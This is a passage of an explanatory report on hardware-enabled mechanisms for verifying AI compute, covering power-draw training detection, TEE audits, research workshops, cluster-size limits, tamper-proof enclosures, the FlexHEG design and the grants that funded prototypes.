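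Adding a rule that checks for the dip in power raised the figure to at least 98%. But Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule with this disguise in mind, so the result is weaker evidence about disguises nobody has tried yet.

The outside probe has a clear advantage over Rahman and Tajdari's earlier classifier, which relied on readings from the GPU's own monitoring software. An operator can forge or replay those readings, but would have to change how the GPU runs the job to fool the probe. Somebody would still have to protect the probe from tampering, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would probably need continuous monitoring on site. They also tested only one GPU, so they have yet to show that the method works on other chips.

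### The ICML workshops

The first ICML *Workshop on Technical AI Governance*, held in Vancouver on 19 July 2025, gave researchers a place to publish work on the agenda's problems. Four of its eight organisers, Bucknall, Reuel, Lisa Soder and Robert Trager, had co-written the agenda. The other four were Carlos Mougan, Siddharth Swaroop, Fazl Barez and Michael Osborne. According to ICML, both technical and policy specialists reviewed each submission. That should help to screen out clever mechanisms with no use in policy, but technical specialists at a machine-learning conference may not know much about attacks on chips.

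The programme lists 27 papers, five as talks and 22 as posters. At least one, *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), reported a working prototype built on security hardware, which ran safety tests on Meta's Llama-3.1 model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). This lets the developer and the auditor keep the model and the test data private, respectively, and lets users check that the model they are dealing with is one that passed.

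The design is close to a two-stage scheme in Reuel and colleagues' section on audits, in which a TEE certifies the system that an auditor examined and users later check each answer against the certificate. The design shows that a TEE can support an audit, but it assumes the TEE is secure, and the question in section 6.2.1 is whether that assumption is justified.

The agenda by O'Gara and colleagues, several of them hardware-security academics, was presented in a ten-minute spotlight talk. This evidence suggests that the 2025 workshop brought in hardware-security researchers but produced little new hardware research.

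The second edition, held in Seoul on 10 July 2026 according to ICML, included more measurements on real chips. Tee and Happel's fingerprints and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier appeared there. The best-paper award went to Naci Cankaya for a method of checking AI inference by rerunning it. Small differences in arithmetic usually prevent an exact match, which can let a cheater hide information. As MIRI explains, Cankaya found that most of these differences come from how a developer arranges the hardware and software. An auditor who knows those details can reproduce the output exactly, even on different hardware.

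In the agenda, Reuel and colleagues named randomness as an obstacle to checking training by repeating it. Cankaya's result addresses a similar problem for inference but leaves the training problem open. The result also depends more on expertise in numerical computing than in tamper protection or side channels.

### Later agendas

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI, with David Abecassis, also had a paper at the 2025 workshop. Scher had written a verification agenda with Lisa Thiergart in November 2024. According to MIRI's summary, the agenda's goals include tracking where AI chips are, checking that they are not doing large-scale training, and certifying tests of AI models. All three goals assume an international agreement between governments that have little trust in each other.

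In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues published *Verification for International AI Governance*, with Reuel and Bucknall among its 27 authors. They judged that, with a serious effort, governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years. One route would be to install narrow-purpose verification devices in data centres and build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, for private computations. This gives hardware designers a more definite task than the question of whether TEEs are useful. The same month, Baker, Kulp and colleagues set out six layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

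*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* comes closer to a full design. Like Cankaya and colleagues' proposal, it avoids relying on a chip that both sides trust and uses network taps to collect evidence. Powerful machines would rerun the AI work, while small, simple devices would handle the tasks on which security depends, such as hashing and comparing data. Engineers would have much less hardware to examine for backdoors. Guards and inspectors would still have to make sure the devices were installed correctly. The post invites engineers and security experts to criticise the plan.

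The most direct appeal to hardware-security researchers came in May 2026, when FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, held the *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) in San Francisco alongside the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Security researchers already attend that conference, so the organisers did not have to persuade them to travel to a machine-learning meeting. More than 100 researchers and engineers came. Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute was among the speakers and presented ways to detect tampering through the physical properties of AI hardware.

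AViD's questions are also more specific about the attacker. They include how to verify computing when an untrusted operator controls the infrastructure, and how to make attestation withstand physical access and compromised firmware. AViD also calls for benchmarks, data sets and red-teaming methods (organised attempts to defeat a system), which would let researchers measure success.

At the meeting, Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined a proposal that could avoid replacing data-centre hardware. A verifier would challenge a chip to prove what is in its memory, or that it has erased that memory. If the memory is full of data the verifier knows, there is no room for a hidden model.

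The organisers also offered quick research grants, with a deadline of 8 June, three weeks after the meeting. Their report, *AViD Workshop 2026*, pointed readers to jobs building prototypes at Amodo, Lucid Computing and RAND, and to an incubator for new organisations at the funder Coefficient Giving. The 2024 agenda did not direct readers to grants, jobs or an incubator.

### Who took up the agenda

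At least one paper with real hardware measurements, by Gargiulo and Kulp, cites Reuel and colleagues' agenda. It does so in its opening sentence, to support the point that a regulator must be able to check what a cluster is doing without trusting its operator. But the same sentence also cites Shavit, Scher and Thiergart, and Baker and colleagues. Kulp had also led RAND's report on hardware mechanisms six months before the agenda appeared, so the agenda can hardly have introduced Kulp to the subject. O'Gara and colleagues cite the agenda for possible uses of TEEs and recommend it to readers interested in other mechanisms.

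Tee and Happel addressed one of the agenda's listed problems without citing the agenda. Reuel and colleagues had asked for chip identities that are hard to fake and suggested using random manufacturing variations, which are essentially what Tee and Happel measured. Tee and Happel instead cite the IAPS location report and Baker and colleagues. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* also cites the IAPS report. Experimenters may find a detailed proposal for one mechanism more useful than a broad catalogue.

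Whether a paper cites the agenda is weak evidence of whether the agenda influenced it. Researchers often choose a topic and then look for papers that justify it, so a citation in an introduction doesn't show that the agenda prompted the work. And the agenda could have influenced Tee and Happel without appearing in their references, since they presented their paper at a workshop series that the agenda's authors had started. Grant applications, or the researchers' own accounts of when and why they chose their projects, would be better evidence.

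## The August 2024 workshop with hardware-security academics

The July 2024 agenda had 33 authors, none of whom listed a hardware-security laboratory as an affiliation. A few weeks later, on 15 August, the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) held a workshop on compute governance. By its count, 14 of the 20 participants were hardware-security professors (Center for AI Safety, 2024). CAIS wanted them to discuss possible research on governing and securing AI chips, and it planned to publish a white paper early the next year. The result was *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, by O'Gara and colleagues.

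### Who took part and who paid

CAIS probably paid for the workshop, although neither its newsletter nor the paper names a funder. The newsletter credits Schmidt Sciences with supporting a CAIS competition, so it might well have mentioned an outside sponsor of the workshop too. The paper's first author, Aidan O'Gara, was an Oxford doctoral student who also worked for Longview Philanthropy. Longview invited proposals for such research in 2025, but that doesn't show that it paid for anything in 2024.

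O'Gara shared lead authorship with Gabriel Kulp of RAND and Will Hodgkins of CAIS. The fourth author from the governance side was James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. The other six were university hardware researchers: Vincent Immler (Oregon State), Aydin Aysu (North Carolina State), Kanad Basu (Texas at Dallas), Shivam Bhasin (Nanyang Technological University in Singapore), Stjepan Picek (Radboud in the Netherlands) and Ankur Srivastava (Maryland). Kulp was also a doctoral student at Oregon State, so he belonged partly to both groups.

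The acknowledgements list ten more participants who could not help with the writing. With the ten authors, that makes 20, which matches CAIS's figure, so presumably six of the 14 professors became authors. That is a good response to one meeting. By comparison, the RAND workshop of April 2024 led only to proceedings.

The paper doesn't list who wrote which part, but several participants had already done closely related research. Immler had designed the tamper-detecting envelope described earlier. Bhasin and Picek had co-written a 2019 paper on working out a neural network's structure from a chip's electromagnetic emissions. Patrick Schaumont, who is thanked in the paper, had co-developed an on-chip sensor that detects tampering from changes in electrical impedance. CAIS therefore mainly had to interest these specialists in a new use for their existing skills.

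### Counting the chips in a cluster

Even an accurate report covers only one chip, so a developer could train a model on 5,000 chips and hand over reports from just 2,000 of them. O'Gara and colleagues call the remedy verifiable cluster configuration, meaning evidence of which chips worked together. The same mechanism could limit how many chips an owner may connect, which could constrain training of the most powerful models because it requires very fast links between chips.

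They describe two designs. In the fixed-set design, which comes from the RAND report by Kulp and colleagues, a manufacturer assembles chips into a pod. The chips communicate at high speed with each other but only slowly with anything outside the pod. They test for changed firmware or added hardware and stop working if they detect either. However, chips in large clusters fail fairly often, so this design needs a secure way to add replacements to a pod that is meant to reject new chips.

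The adjustable-cap design gives each chip a cryptographic identity, which other chips check before they exchange data with it. Each chip also stores a limit on how many chips it may communicate with, and only a trusted party such as a regulator can change that limit. Being able to change the limit makes it easier to accommodate repairs and customers who have permission for larger clusters. It also creates a new target, since an attacker could try to forge the instruction that raises the limit.

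It is not obvious which piece of equipment should enforce the limit. Nvidia's management software can map an entire cluster, but the owner runs that software and could easily tamper with it. Network cards and switches detect only the devices directly connected to them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic that leaves a chip, so that whoever issues the keys decides which chips can communicate. Nvidia's H100 could already encrypt traffic to the server's main processor, but the fast links between GPUs would probably have needed their own encryption circuits. Nvidia's Blackwell systems now encrypt those links, but a regulator would still need some control over the keys.

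The most serious attack requires compromising only a few chips. In data-parallel training, groups of chips train copies of one model on different data and regularly average their updates. An owner with eight permitted pods of 1,000 chips each could have each pod average its own updates, then use one compromised chip per pod to pass the averages to the other pods. Eight compromised chips might then turn eight legal clusters into one illegal cluster of 8,000, although the slow outside connections would slow training somewhat. Ansari's argument that a state could hardly alter thousands of chips one by one applies to licences and operation counters, which an owner has to defeat on every chip, but much less to a limit on cluster size.

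An owner might also send the data through the servers' main processors, which would avoid breaking any chips but again lose some speed. Better methods for training across distant sites would make both tricks more attractive. O'Gara and colleagues expect such methods to weaken cluster limits and reports on training more than they weaken licensing or location checks.

### Meters, clocks and small security modules

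Some of the paper's most useful suggestions concern ordinary components. A meter that counts operations has to keep its count through a power cut, but writing every count to flash memory would be too slow and would wear out the memory. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the running count in fast memory and copying it to flash about once an hour. A capacitor would hold enough charge to save the latest value if the power failed. Petrie's firmware licence was meant for chips already on sale, so it could not rely on a capacitor and discarded the unused balance at every restart.

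A secure clock would help with licensing too. If a licence allows a certain amount of computation but has no expiry date, an owner can save up licences and use them all at once. A clock that keeps calendar time would let the chip reject old licences. The owner might then try to slow the clock by changing its temperature or disturbing its power supply, so designers would have to protect it against both.

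O'Gara and colleagues also doubt that every mechanism needs a trusted execution environment (TEE). For counting operations, a meter that the owner cannot reset and a small module that only encrypts, signs and checks signatures might be enough. Engineers have a better chance of proving mathematically that certain attacks on a small module are impossible. However, the module would sign a false count if it received one, so the connection between the meter and the module also needs protection.

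### Tamper protection and the attacker's budget

The paper defines "tamper-proof" relative to the attacker. A device is tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the ability and money to tamper with it, and tamper-resistant if some relevant attackers can afford to tamper with it but others cannot. The same enclosure could therefore be tamper-proof under domestic rules, where the likely attacker is a company that fears being caught, but only tamper-resistant under a treaty between rival states.

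An enclosure's rating can also fall over time. Scanning electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can alter them, are both becoming cheaper. Governments can't simply keep them off the market, because chip manufacturers need similar techniques to find out why their own products fail. Data centres replace AI chips every two or three years, which helps defenders because attackers may have to start again if each generation fixes the last one's flaws. But old chips still work after newer ones come out, and a state breaking a treaty might want to use them.

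An intrusion can be detected by a mesh of fine conductors around the device, which senses a break, or by sensors that measure changes in the enclosure's capacitance or resistance. An anti-tamper radio sends radio waves around the inside of the enclosure and monitors their reflections, which a hole or a probe would probably change. O'Gara and colleagues recommend making several such systems check and trigger one another, so that an attacker cannot study and defeat them separately.

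The response to an intrusion is harder to design for governance than for banking. A thief who opens a bank's security module wants the keys inside, so erasing the keys defeats the attack. The owner of an AI chip may want only its computing power, and would not mind losing a regulator's key if the chip kept running. The response therefore has to disable the chip. It could erase a key that the chip needs to start, blow internal fuses, or delete the calibration data for its connections.

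More drastic options include releasing acid onto the silicon or igniting nanothermite, a thin layer of reactive particles that would destroy the circuits with heat. A less destructive option is to build an essential function in programmable logic and erase the logic's configuration, which would remove the function from the chip just as erasing a stored secret would remove the secret.

### An enclosure that makes its own key

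Most of these alarms need electricity, so an attacker may prefer to work while the chip is in a warehouse or on a ship. One answer is a battery inside the enclosure. O'Gara and colleagues compare shipping chips under constant power to shipping food under refrigeration. Immler's envelope, which needs no battery, is a physical unclonable function (PUF), the general name for hardware that derives a key from its own manufacturing variations. It works in four steps:

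1. When the power comes on, sensing circuits measure the envelope and derive the key from the measurements.
2. The device uses the key to decrypt the information it needs to run.
3. The same circuits then switch from deriving the key to watching the envelope.
4. If they detect tampering, they delete both the key and the decrypted data.

An attack with the power off makes the first step fail, and an attack during operation triggers the fourth. This protects a chip much better than a PUF based on variations in the chip's own memory cells, which can provide a key but does not reveal whether someone has opened the chip's package.

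Immler won the best-paper award at HOST in 2018 for this work, so the idea has convinced specialists. Adapting it to an AI chip is a separate project, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a tamper-evident secure enclosure first among its projects for future work.

### Why smart-card methods do not transfer easily

Much of the existing research on tamper protection deals with smart cards and other low-power chips, so it doesn't address the cooling needed by an AI chip that draws hundreds of watts. A mesh that works well around a small sealed module may be useless around a chip with pipes or a large metal plate attached.

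The joins between an AI chip's pieces of silicon are another weakness, because an attacker might take the processor and memory apart and reassemble them without touching the best-protected piece. Reports in November 2023 described Chinese factories doing something similar with whole graphics cards, dismantling Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards and rebuilding them for AI work. One defence is to pair components so that each works only with its approved partner. But pairing and sealing both make repairs harder, and operators of large clusters frequently replace faulty parts.

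False alarms also limit how drastic the response to tampering can be. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 10,000 would have nearly three a day. If each alarm set off nanothermite, the owner would lose about 1,000 chips a year without any attack. AI chips therefore need either much more reliable sensors or a milder response, which would give a determined attacker more time.

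O'Gara and colleagues want researchers to test existing protections at the power levels, clock speeds and package designs of real AI chips. They recognise that this may be difficult without help from the chips' designers. As a substitute, they suggest field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a researcher can reconfigure. Using FPGAs would make the work affordable for a university and would suit questions about meters and licences. It would be less informative about enclosures, because most of the difficulty there comes from the heat and packaging of a real AI chip.

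### The Clipper chip

Researchers may also be reluctant because they dislike what the technology could become. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which contained a backdoor that let government agencies access people's voice messages once they had established their authority to do so. Officials wanted telephone equipment to include the chip and said it would help them stop terrorists. Critics objected to the loss of privacy and to technical weaknesses that could let information leak. The chip was never widely used.

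The comparison is uncomfortable because hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs), like Clipper, put a function in the hardware that serves a government and that the owner cannot remove. A monthly count of operations would still reveal far less than access to private conversations, and a rule for data-centre chips would not affect the public's telephones. But some HEMs would inspect the training data or the model itself, and offline licensing would let a regulator stop a company's computers, which Clipper could not do.

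O'Gara and colleagues expect researchers, as well as the public, to be sceptical of anything that sounds like Clipper. They don't mention anyone who refused to take part for this reason, so distrust is a plausible but unproven explanation for low interest. Some hardware-security researchers have also worked for the state. Immler, for example, spent more than two years as a cryptanalysis expert at a German government agency that serves the police and intelligence services.

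The paper proposes several safeguards. Governments would monitor only high-end data-centre chips, and perhaps only for catastrophic or national-security risks. Chips would disclose the minimum information, with the owner's knowledge and ideally consent. Officials would work within legal limits and review the rules at least once a year. Updates to the mechanism might need approval from several countries, so that no single government could repurpose it for surveillance.

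Some of these safeguards involve difficult trade-offs. A chip that enforced a rule itself and reported nothing would protect privacy very well, but it would give regulators direct control over what owners can run. If several countries had to approve each update, any one of them could delay an urgent security fix. Publishing the design would let AI developers check that it contained no secret reporting channel, but chip firms would worry about copying and about helping attackers. These are partly engineering problems, so sceptical researchers would be particularly useful in a project to solve them.

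### An agenda that appeared in several places

The paper counts as an agenda on the scale above. It lists 24 open research questions: eight on location, seven on cluster configuration, five on licensing and four on reports about training and use. At least one, on how a regulator should issue licences, is mainly a policy question, as the paper acknowledges.

O'Gara and colleagues presented the work at the first ICML governance workshop in July 2025. The paper also appeared in the journal *SuperIntelligence*, but that adds little evidence of review by hardware specialists. According to the journal's instructions, *Submissions*, authors can opt out of peer review by ticking a box, so publication there does not show whether referees examined this paper. Peer review wouldn't change the paper's place on the scale, because it would still be a list of open problems.

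It is a better guide for a laboratory than the broad catalogue of July 2024. It adopts the three classes of adversary from the CNAS report, explains what existing tamper protection can do, and suggests equipment that a university could buy. It still offered no grants, and no chip company had agreed to help.

### The authors since the workshop

Of the ten authors, only Kulp has an easily found later experiment on the paper's questions. In that study, Gargiulo and Kulp identified AI training from a GPU's power draw. It addresses the first two questions on the list, namely which measurements best distinguish kinds of AI work and whether they still do so when the owner tries to fool them. The study also cites the workshop paper, with several others, on the need for measurement channels that an owner cannot tamper with. But Kulp was already working on the subject before the workshop, so the experiment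 is poor evidence that the meeting recruited anyone.

Kulp now runs Intelligence Security Laboratories, a non-profit that works to protect the most sensitive AI data centres from sophisticated attackers and depends on philanthropic money, according to F4 Fund. Kulp also supervises newcomers through MATS, a research-training programme. They look for information leaking from a data-centre GPU, using an oscilloscope on its power supply and an electromagnetic probe near the chip. In one project, they try to guess a user's text from which parts of a model are active.

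Applicants need to have trained or fine-tuned a language model but do not need hardware experience, according to *Gabriel Kulp*, the project's mentor page at MATS. The project teaches hardware measurement to people who already know about AI, which is roughly the reverse of what CAIS tried. This may quickly produce more experiments like the power study, but it is less likely to supply designers of tamper-proof enclosures, whose skills take years to acquire.

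There is much less public evidence of what the six academics have done. Aysu, Bhasin, Picek and Srivastava do not appear to have published governance experiments by late 2026, and it is unclear whether Basu has. Immler, whose envelope is perhaps the most relevant earlier work by any of the six, was not accepting new students in October 2026. Vincent Immler's faculty page at Oregon State University gives next-generation attacks and defences as the main research interest and does not mention AI governance. Immler's personal page, which seems to date from 2024, lists students but not their topics.

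This is only weak evidence that they went back to their usual subjects. Grants and student projects can run for years before anyone outside hears of them, and building and testing an enclosure would take longer than most. But at least one other participant has published on AI governance since. Daniel Holcomb, whom the workshop paper thanks, co-wrote *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), which came out 18 months after the meeting. His attendance doesn't prove that the workshop led to that paper, but the paper is a good reason to also follow the eight professors who didn't write the agenda.

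### Shonan Meeting 253

Bhasin and Picek brought the subject to other hardware specialists, but only briefly. With Kota Yoshida of AIST, a Japanese research institute, they organised a four-day meeting at Shonan Village Center in Japan for 14–17 September 2026. The NII Shonan Meeting announcement, *Cutting-edge AI and Hardware Security*, is mostly about using AI to attack and defend hardware, for example with machine learning that helps an attacker extract keys from power measurements or predict the output of a PUF.

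Only one sentence mentions HEMs. It comes at the end of a long paragraph and repeats the abstract of the workshop paper almost word for word. HEMs are not named in any of the 13 listed topics, though the topics on attacks against AI accelerators and on hardware roots of trust for secure AI applications could include them. The interest seems real but minor, and it is mainly in bringing AI to hardware security, whereas CAIS had hoped to bring hardware security to AI governance.

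Participants had a chance to change the workshop's emphasis after it was announced. The organisers planned to ask them, about three months before the meeting, which problems they wanted to discuss, and to hold brainstorming sessions that could continue from one day to the next. They also planned to write a report on the results. If that report describes a session on HEMs, it would be much better evidence of interest than a sentence in the invitation.

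## The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round for FlexHEG prototypes

The August 2024 workshop gave hardware-security professors a list of research questions but no money to work on them. By September, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant recommendations for a small group of donors, was offering funding. Its call for applications, *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), invited companies, charities and individuals to develop parts of one design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG).

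The idea came from David Dalrymple of ARIA, the British research agency. Dalrymple, Petrie, Aarne and Nora Ammann, also of ARIA, set it out in their interim report of August 2024. A memo from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), invited funders to reuse its wording in their own calls. SFF did, and several passages of its call match the memo or the interim report almost word for word.

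### How FlexHEG would work

A FlexHEG device would seal an AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second, much simpler chip, the guarantee processor. Unlike Petrie's offline licence, which enforces one kind of rule, the guarantee processor is a general-purpose computer, so governments could agree on a new rule years after a chip left the factory and send it out as an update.

Suppose several states agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a developer starts a training run on 10,000 FlexHEG chips. On each chip, the following would happen:

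1. The developer's program and data reach the interlock, a component on the path into the AI chip. The guarantee processor can read whatever passes through it.
2. The guarantee processor checks the work against the current rules. If the work would break the limit, the interlock blocks it, which does no damage to the chip.
3. If the work is allowed, the AI chip runs it while the guarantee processor counts the operations.
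4. The results leave through the interlock, which encrypts them so that only approved chips can read them and attaches a log of the operations so far.
5. When training ends, the guarantee processor signs a certificate that the model took fewer than 10^26 operations. The certificate doesn't need to give the exact number or reveal how the developer trained the model.

Counting operations is hard because chips pass results back and forth. Suppose chip 1 performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip 2, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. If each chip kept a single running total, chip 2 would report 3,000, the correct figure, but chip 1 would then add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, therefore propose that each log have a separate entry for every chip that contributed. When new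 data arrives, the device keeps the higher of the old and new figures for each chip. A log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes these chips normally exchange.

An owner could still stop just below the limit, save the partly trained model elsewhere and load it again disguised as training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest allowing large amounts of outside data only if an auditor has inspected it or can show that it existed months earlier. With a three-month delay, a developer who wanted 10^27 operations would need ten runs in a row and spend more than two years waiting between them.

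Choosing where to put the interlock involves trade-offs. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its own memory, 900 gigabytes with neighbouring GPUs and 128 gigabytes with the rest of the system. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the memory traffic would take computing power equal to about 11% of the chip's, compared with 3% for the links between GPUs and 0.5% for the rest. They favour putting the interlock in the network card, because another company could make a replacement card without Nvidia's chip designs. But a network card is not on the direct links between neighbouring GPUs. It could read the GPUs' memory to find out more, although a sophisticated attacker might be able to fake those readings.

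### Changing the rules

The guarantee processor would accept new rules only if enough authorised parties had signed them. If five states held signing keys and any four had to agree, no single state could impose or block a rule. The processor would compute a hash of the new firmware, check each signature against its list of signers, ignore duplicates, and install the update once it had four valid signatures.

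An owner might refuse to install a stricter rule. To prevent this, the chip could need a new licence every three months or so, and each licence would name the oldest firmware version the chip may run. This would give the signers a lot of power over owners, so the designers suggest a permanent fallback, such as a simple limit on cluster size, that an owner could always return to. But if somebody found a security flaw in the fallback, the signers could not fix it without the owners' cooperation.

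### Keeping the owner out

The enclosure has to stop the owner from bypassing the interlock. If its sensors detect an intrusion, the device erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the AI chip. One way to disable the chip is to scatter thousands or millions of one-time fuses through its circuits, with capacitors nearby to supply the energy to set them. The tamper circuits would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could use that processor to destroy chips remotely.

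Most of this was still unproven when SFF opened its call. The interim report by Petrie and colleagues assessed each component and ended with 11 research questions. Their main findings were:

| Component | State in August 2024 | What remained unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor | Existing secure processors met the minimum requirements | How to convince rival states that it had no backdoor |
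| Interlock | Probably feasible, at a cost that depended on the GPU's design | How far to trust the GPU's reports on its own memory and use |
| Rule updates | Feasible with ordinary digital signatures | How to recover from a faulty update or a stolen key |
| Encrypted links | The H100 could encrypt only some of its traffic | How much power, space and delay full encryption would add |
| Secure enclosure | Products existed for small cryptographic devices | How to let the heat out, and whether a state could break in |
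| Tamper response | Probably possible to manufacture | Whether an attacker could repair the fuses on many chips |

Petrie and colleagues calculated that if a copper wall 2 centimetres thick separated a 700-watt chip from its cooling system, the chip would run about 42°C hotter than the outside of the wall. That might be tolerable for an H100, but Nvidia's newer B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. They suggested keeping a liquid-cooling loop inside the enclosure and passing the heat through an exchanger at the enclosure's edge. Nobody had yet done the thermal calculations for a specific design.

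A proof of concept was already under way, using off-the-shelf parts that cost less than $5,000 per unit. Its builders wanted something that other researchers could improve, and did not intend it to meet all the security requirements.

### What SFF offered

SFF expected to distribute between $1 million and $4 million. It extended the deadline to 6 October 2024 and planned to award the grants by the end of December. Charities in most countries could apply, but companies and individuals had to be in the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia.

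Applicants could propose to build a component, design one on paper or combine several into a working system. They could also propose to try to break the designs or challenge the assumptions behind FlexHEG, so hardware-security researchers who doubted the idea could apply too.

SFF set an ambitious goal of moving components from a technology readiness level (TRL) of 2–4 to 6–7, with documented prototypes within 12 months. TRL 6 or 7 usually means a prototype works under realistic conditions, whereas some of these components had not got beyond early laboratory tests. SFF also offered to pay more for faster work, including bonuses for finishing by agreed dates.

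Each application had to state what would count as success. SFF's examples were a prototype with a demonstration video, full documentation and all design files, or a report with a detailed technical design. It suggested a post on Hackaday, a website for electronics enthusiasts, as one way to document a prototype. By default, grantees had to release their work under open licences, but SFF allowed exceptions for parts such as tamper sensors, which might be easier to defeat if their designs were public.

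SFF did not ask for refereed papers, which was reasonable for a funder that wanted results quickly, because a video and schematics can show whether something works sooner than a journal article can. But a grantee could meet all the terms without submitting anything to specialists who attack hardware for a living. SFF offered feedback and contact with other FlexHEG developers, which could help with design but would not replace an independent attack.

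### Who got the money

Four advisers assessed the applications. Each estimated the value of giving each applicant more money, and the donors decided how much weight to give each adviser before making final adjustments. Only two of the advisers, Matthew Gray and Richard Mallah, agreed to be named, so it is unclear whether any of the four was a hardware-security specialist.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund published nine recommended grants. The donors were Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the non-profit listed as Petrie's affiliation in the workshop paper; and Blake Borgeson.

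| Recipient | Type | Tallinn | FLI | Borgeson | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | Company | $1,094,000 | $0 | $135,000 | $1,229,000 |
| Earendil, Security Layers Project | Company | $682,000 | $0 | $96,000 | $778,000 |
| Earendil, Standards Infrastructure Project | Company | $547,000 | $0 | $17,000 | $564,000 |
| TamperSec | Company | $376,000 | $0 | $85,000 | $461,000 |
| University of Southern California | University | $0 | $493,000 | $19,000 | $512,000 |
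| Oregon State University | University | $0 | $254,000 | $17,000 | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and UMass Amherst | Universities | $0 | $209,000 | $24,000 | $233,000 |
| Mila | Non-profit institute | $0 | $23,000 | $6,000 | $29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | Non-profit | $0 | $21,000 | $1,000 | $22,000 |

The grants add up to $4,099,000, which matches SFF's rounded total of $4.1 million. Companies received $3,032,000, or 74%. Universities received $1,016,000, or 25%, and the two non-profits shared $51,000. Worcester Polytechnic was to get two-thirds of its joint grant with UMass Amherst, or about $155,000.

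All of Tallinn's money went to companies, and all of FLI's went to universities and non-profits. Without FLI, the three university grants would have totaled $60,000. The published list doesn't explain this split. Neither does the rule that SFF could make grants to companies in only four countries, because all the university recipients were in the United States.

These figures are recommendations rather than confirmed payments. SFF warned that some grants might fall through and that it might add others later. FLI's *2024 Grants* confirms that FLI took part in the round but does not establish what each recipient received. Longterm Wiki, a site that collects grant data, also lists a $500,000 grant from Tallinn in 2024 to the company Saturn Data for FlexHEG prototypes. That grant came through a different process and is not part of the $4.1 million.

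SFF described every grant as general support, with Earendil's supporting the two named projects. SFF had asked applicants to specify what they would deliver, but the descriptions don't include this, so the public can't see what each recipient promised.

### What the grants produced

Amodo received the largest grant, but by December 2026 it had no easily found FlexHEG design report, code release or refereed paper. It did supply the instrumented H200 that Gargiulo and Kulp used to detect AI training from a GPU's power draw. Equipment that outside researchers can use is a valuable result, but it is unclear whether SFF's money paid for it. Petrie and Aarne also mention a FlexHEG prototype that takes detailed power measurements, but it has no clear link to a particular grant in this round either.

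TamperSec is working on the enclosure. In a hiring post, jonathan h describes a product meant to stop attackers from making changes as small as a few nanometres to AI chips. No design or test of that enclosure appeared to be public by December 2026. TamperSec may have good reason to keep the details private, and SFF's exception for tamper-related designs could allow it to, but outsiders then have only the company's description. Jonathan Happel of TamperSec co-wrote the preprint on GPU fingerprinting described earlier, but it deals with location and doesn't test an enclosure.

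Searches likewise found no report, code or paper that named either of Earendil's two projects. One public experiment may be connected to the round. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas, reported tests of small commercial explosive charges as a tamper response. The speaker thanked SFF and the FlexHEG community but did not name a grant.

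The experiment used Nvidia P100 GPUs, and licensed specialists handled the explosives. Four of the eight tests clearly destroyed the chip, one dislodged it, and the other three left it intact or had little clear effect. Because the method works in some arrangements and fails in others, it is not ready for immediate use, although the speaker presented it as suitable for that. SFF had also asked for ways to disable a chip without creating major new safety hazards, and the speaker acknowledged that a product would need containment and safety certification. The tests are still useful evidence about one part of the design, but they rank on the scale as a prototype or measurement, not as refereed work.

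Researchers at Worcester Polytechnic and UMass Amherst, which shared a grant, have since worked on measuring GPU use (covered in the next section). It is unclear what the grants to Oregon State, the University of Southern California, Mila and the Center for AI Safety led to, and SFF did not name the researchers they supported. Immler and Kulp were both at Oregon State, so one or both may have benefited.

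The evidence does not show that any component reached TRL 6 or 7 within the 12 months SFF had hoped for, though the companies may have built more than they published.

### The April 2025 reports

The fullest public account of FlexHEG came from outside the round. It is a three-part study commissioned by ARIA and completed in April 2025. Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple wrote the overview, and Petrie and Aarne wrote the part on technical options. The third part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), discusses treaties and other uses between states. None of the four authors was a hardware-security academic. The study is a paper design that specifies mechanisms in some detail but reports no new hardware tests.

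Petrie and Aarne proposed four projects, and their estimates show how small the SFF round was for its goals:

| Project | Estimated work |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 person-years |
| Guarantee processor | 2–4 person-years to study existing chips, then 10–40 to design a new component |
| Accurate record of the computation across many chips | About 24 person-years |
| Automatic checks of that record against the rules | 4 person-years for basic rules, and 10 or more for complex ones |

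Even the low estimates add up to more than 40 person-years. Petrie and Aarne put the cost of the whole programme at $10 million to $100 million, so the entire SFF round was less than half the minimum. SFF's money could pay for useful components but was unlikely to produce a complete, well-tested system. In 2025, Longview Philanthropy opened another call, *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, which covered a wider range of hardware.

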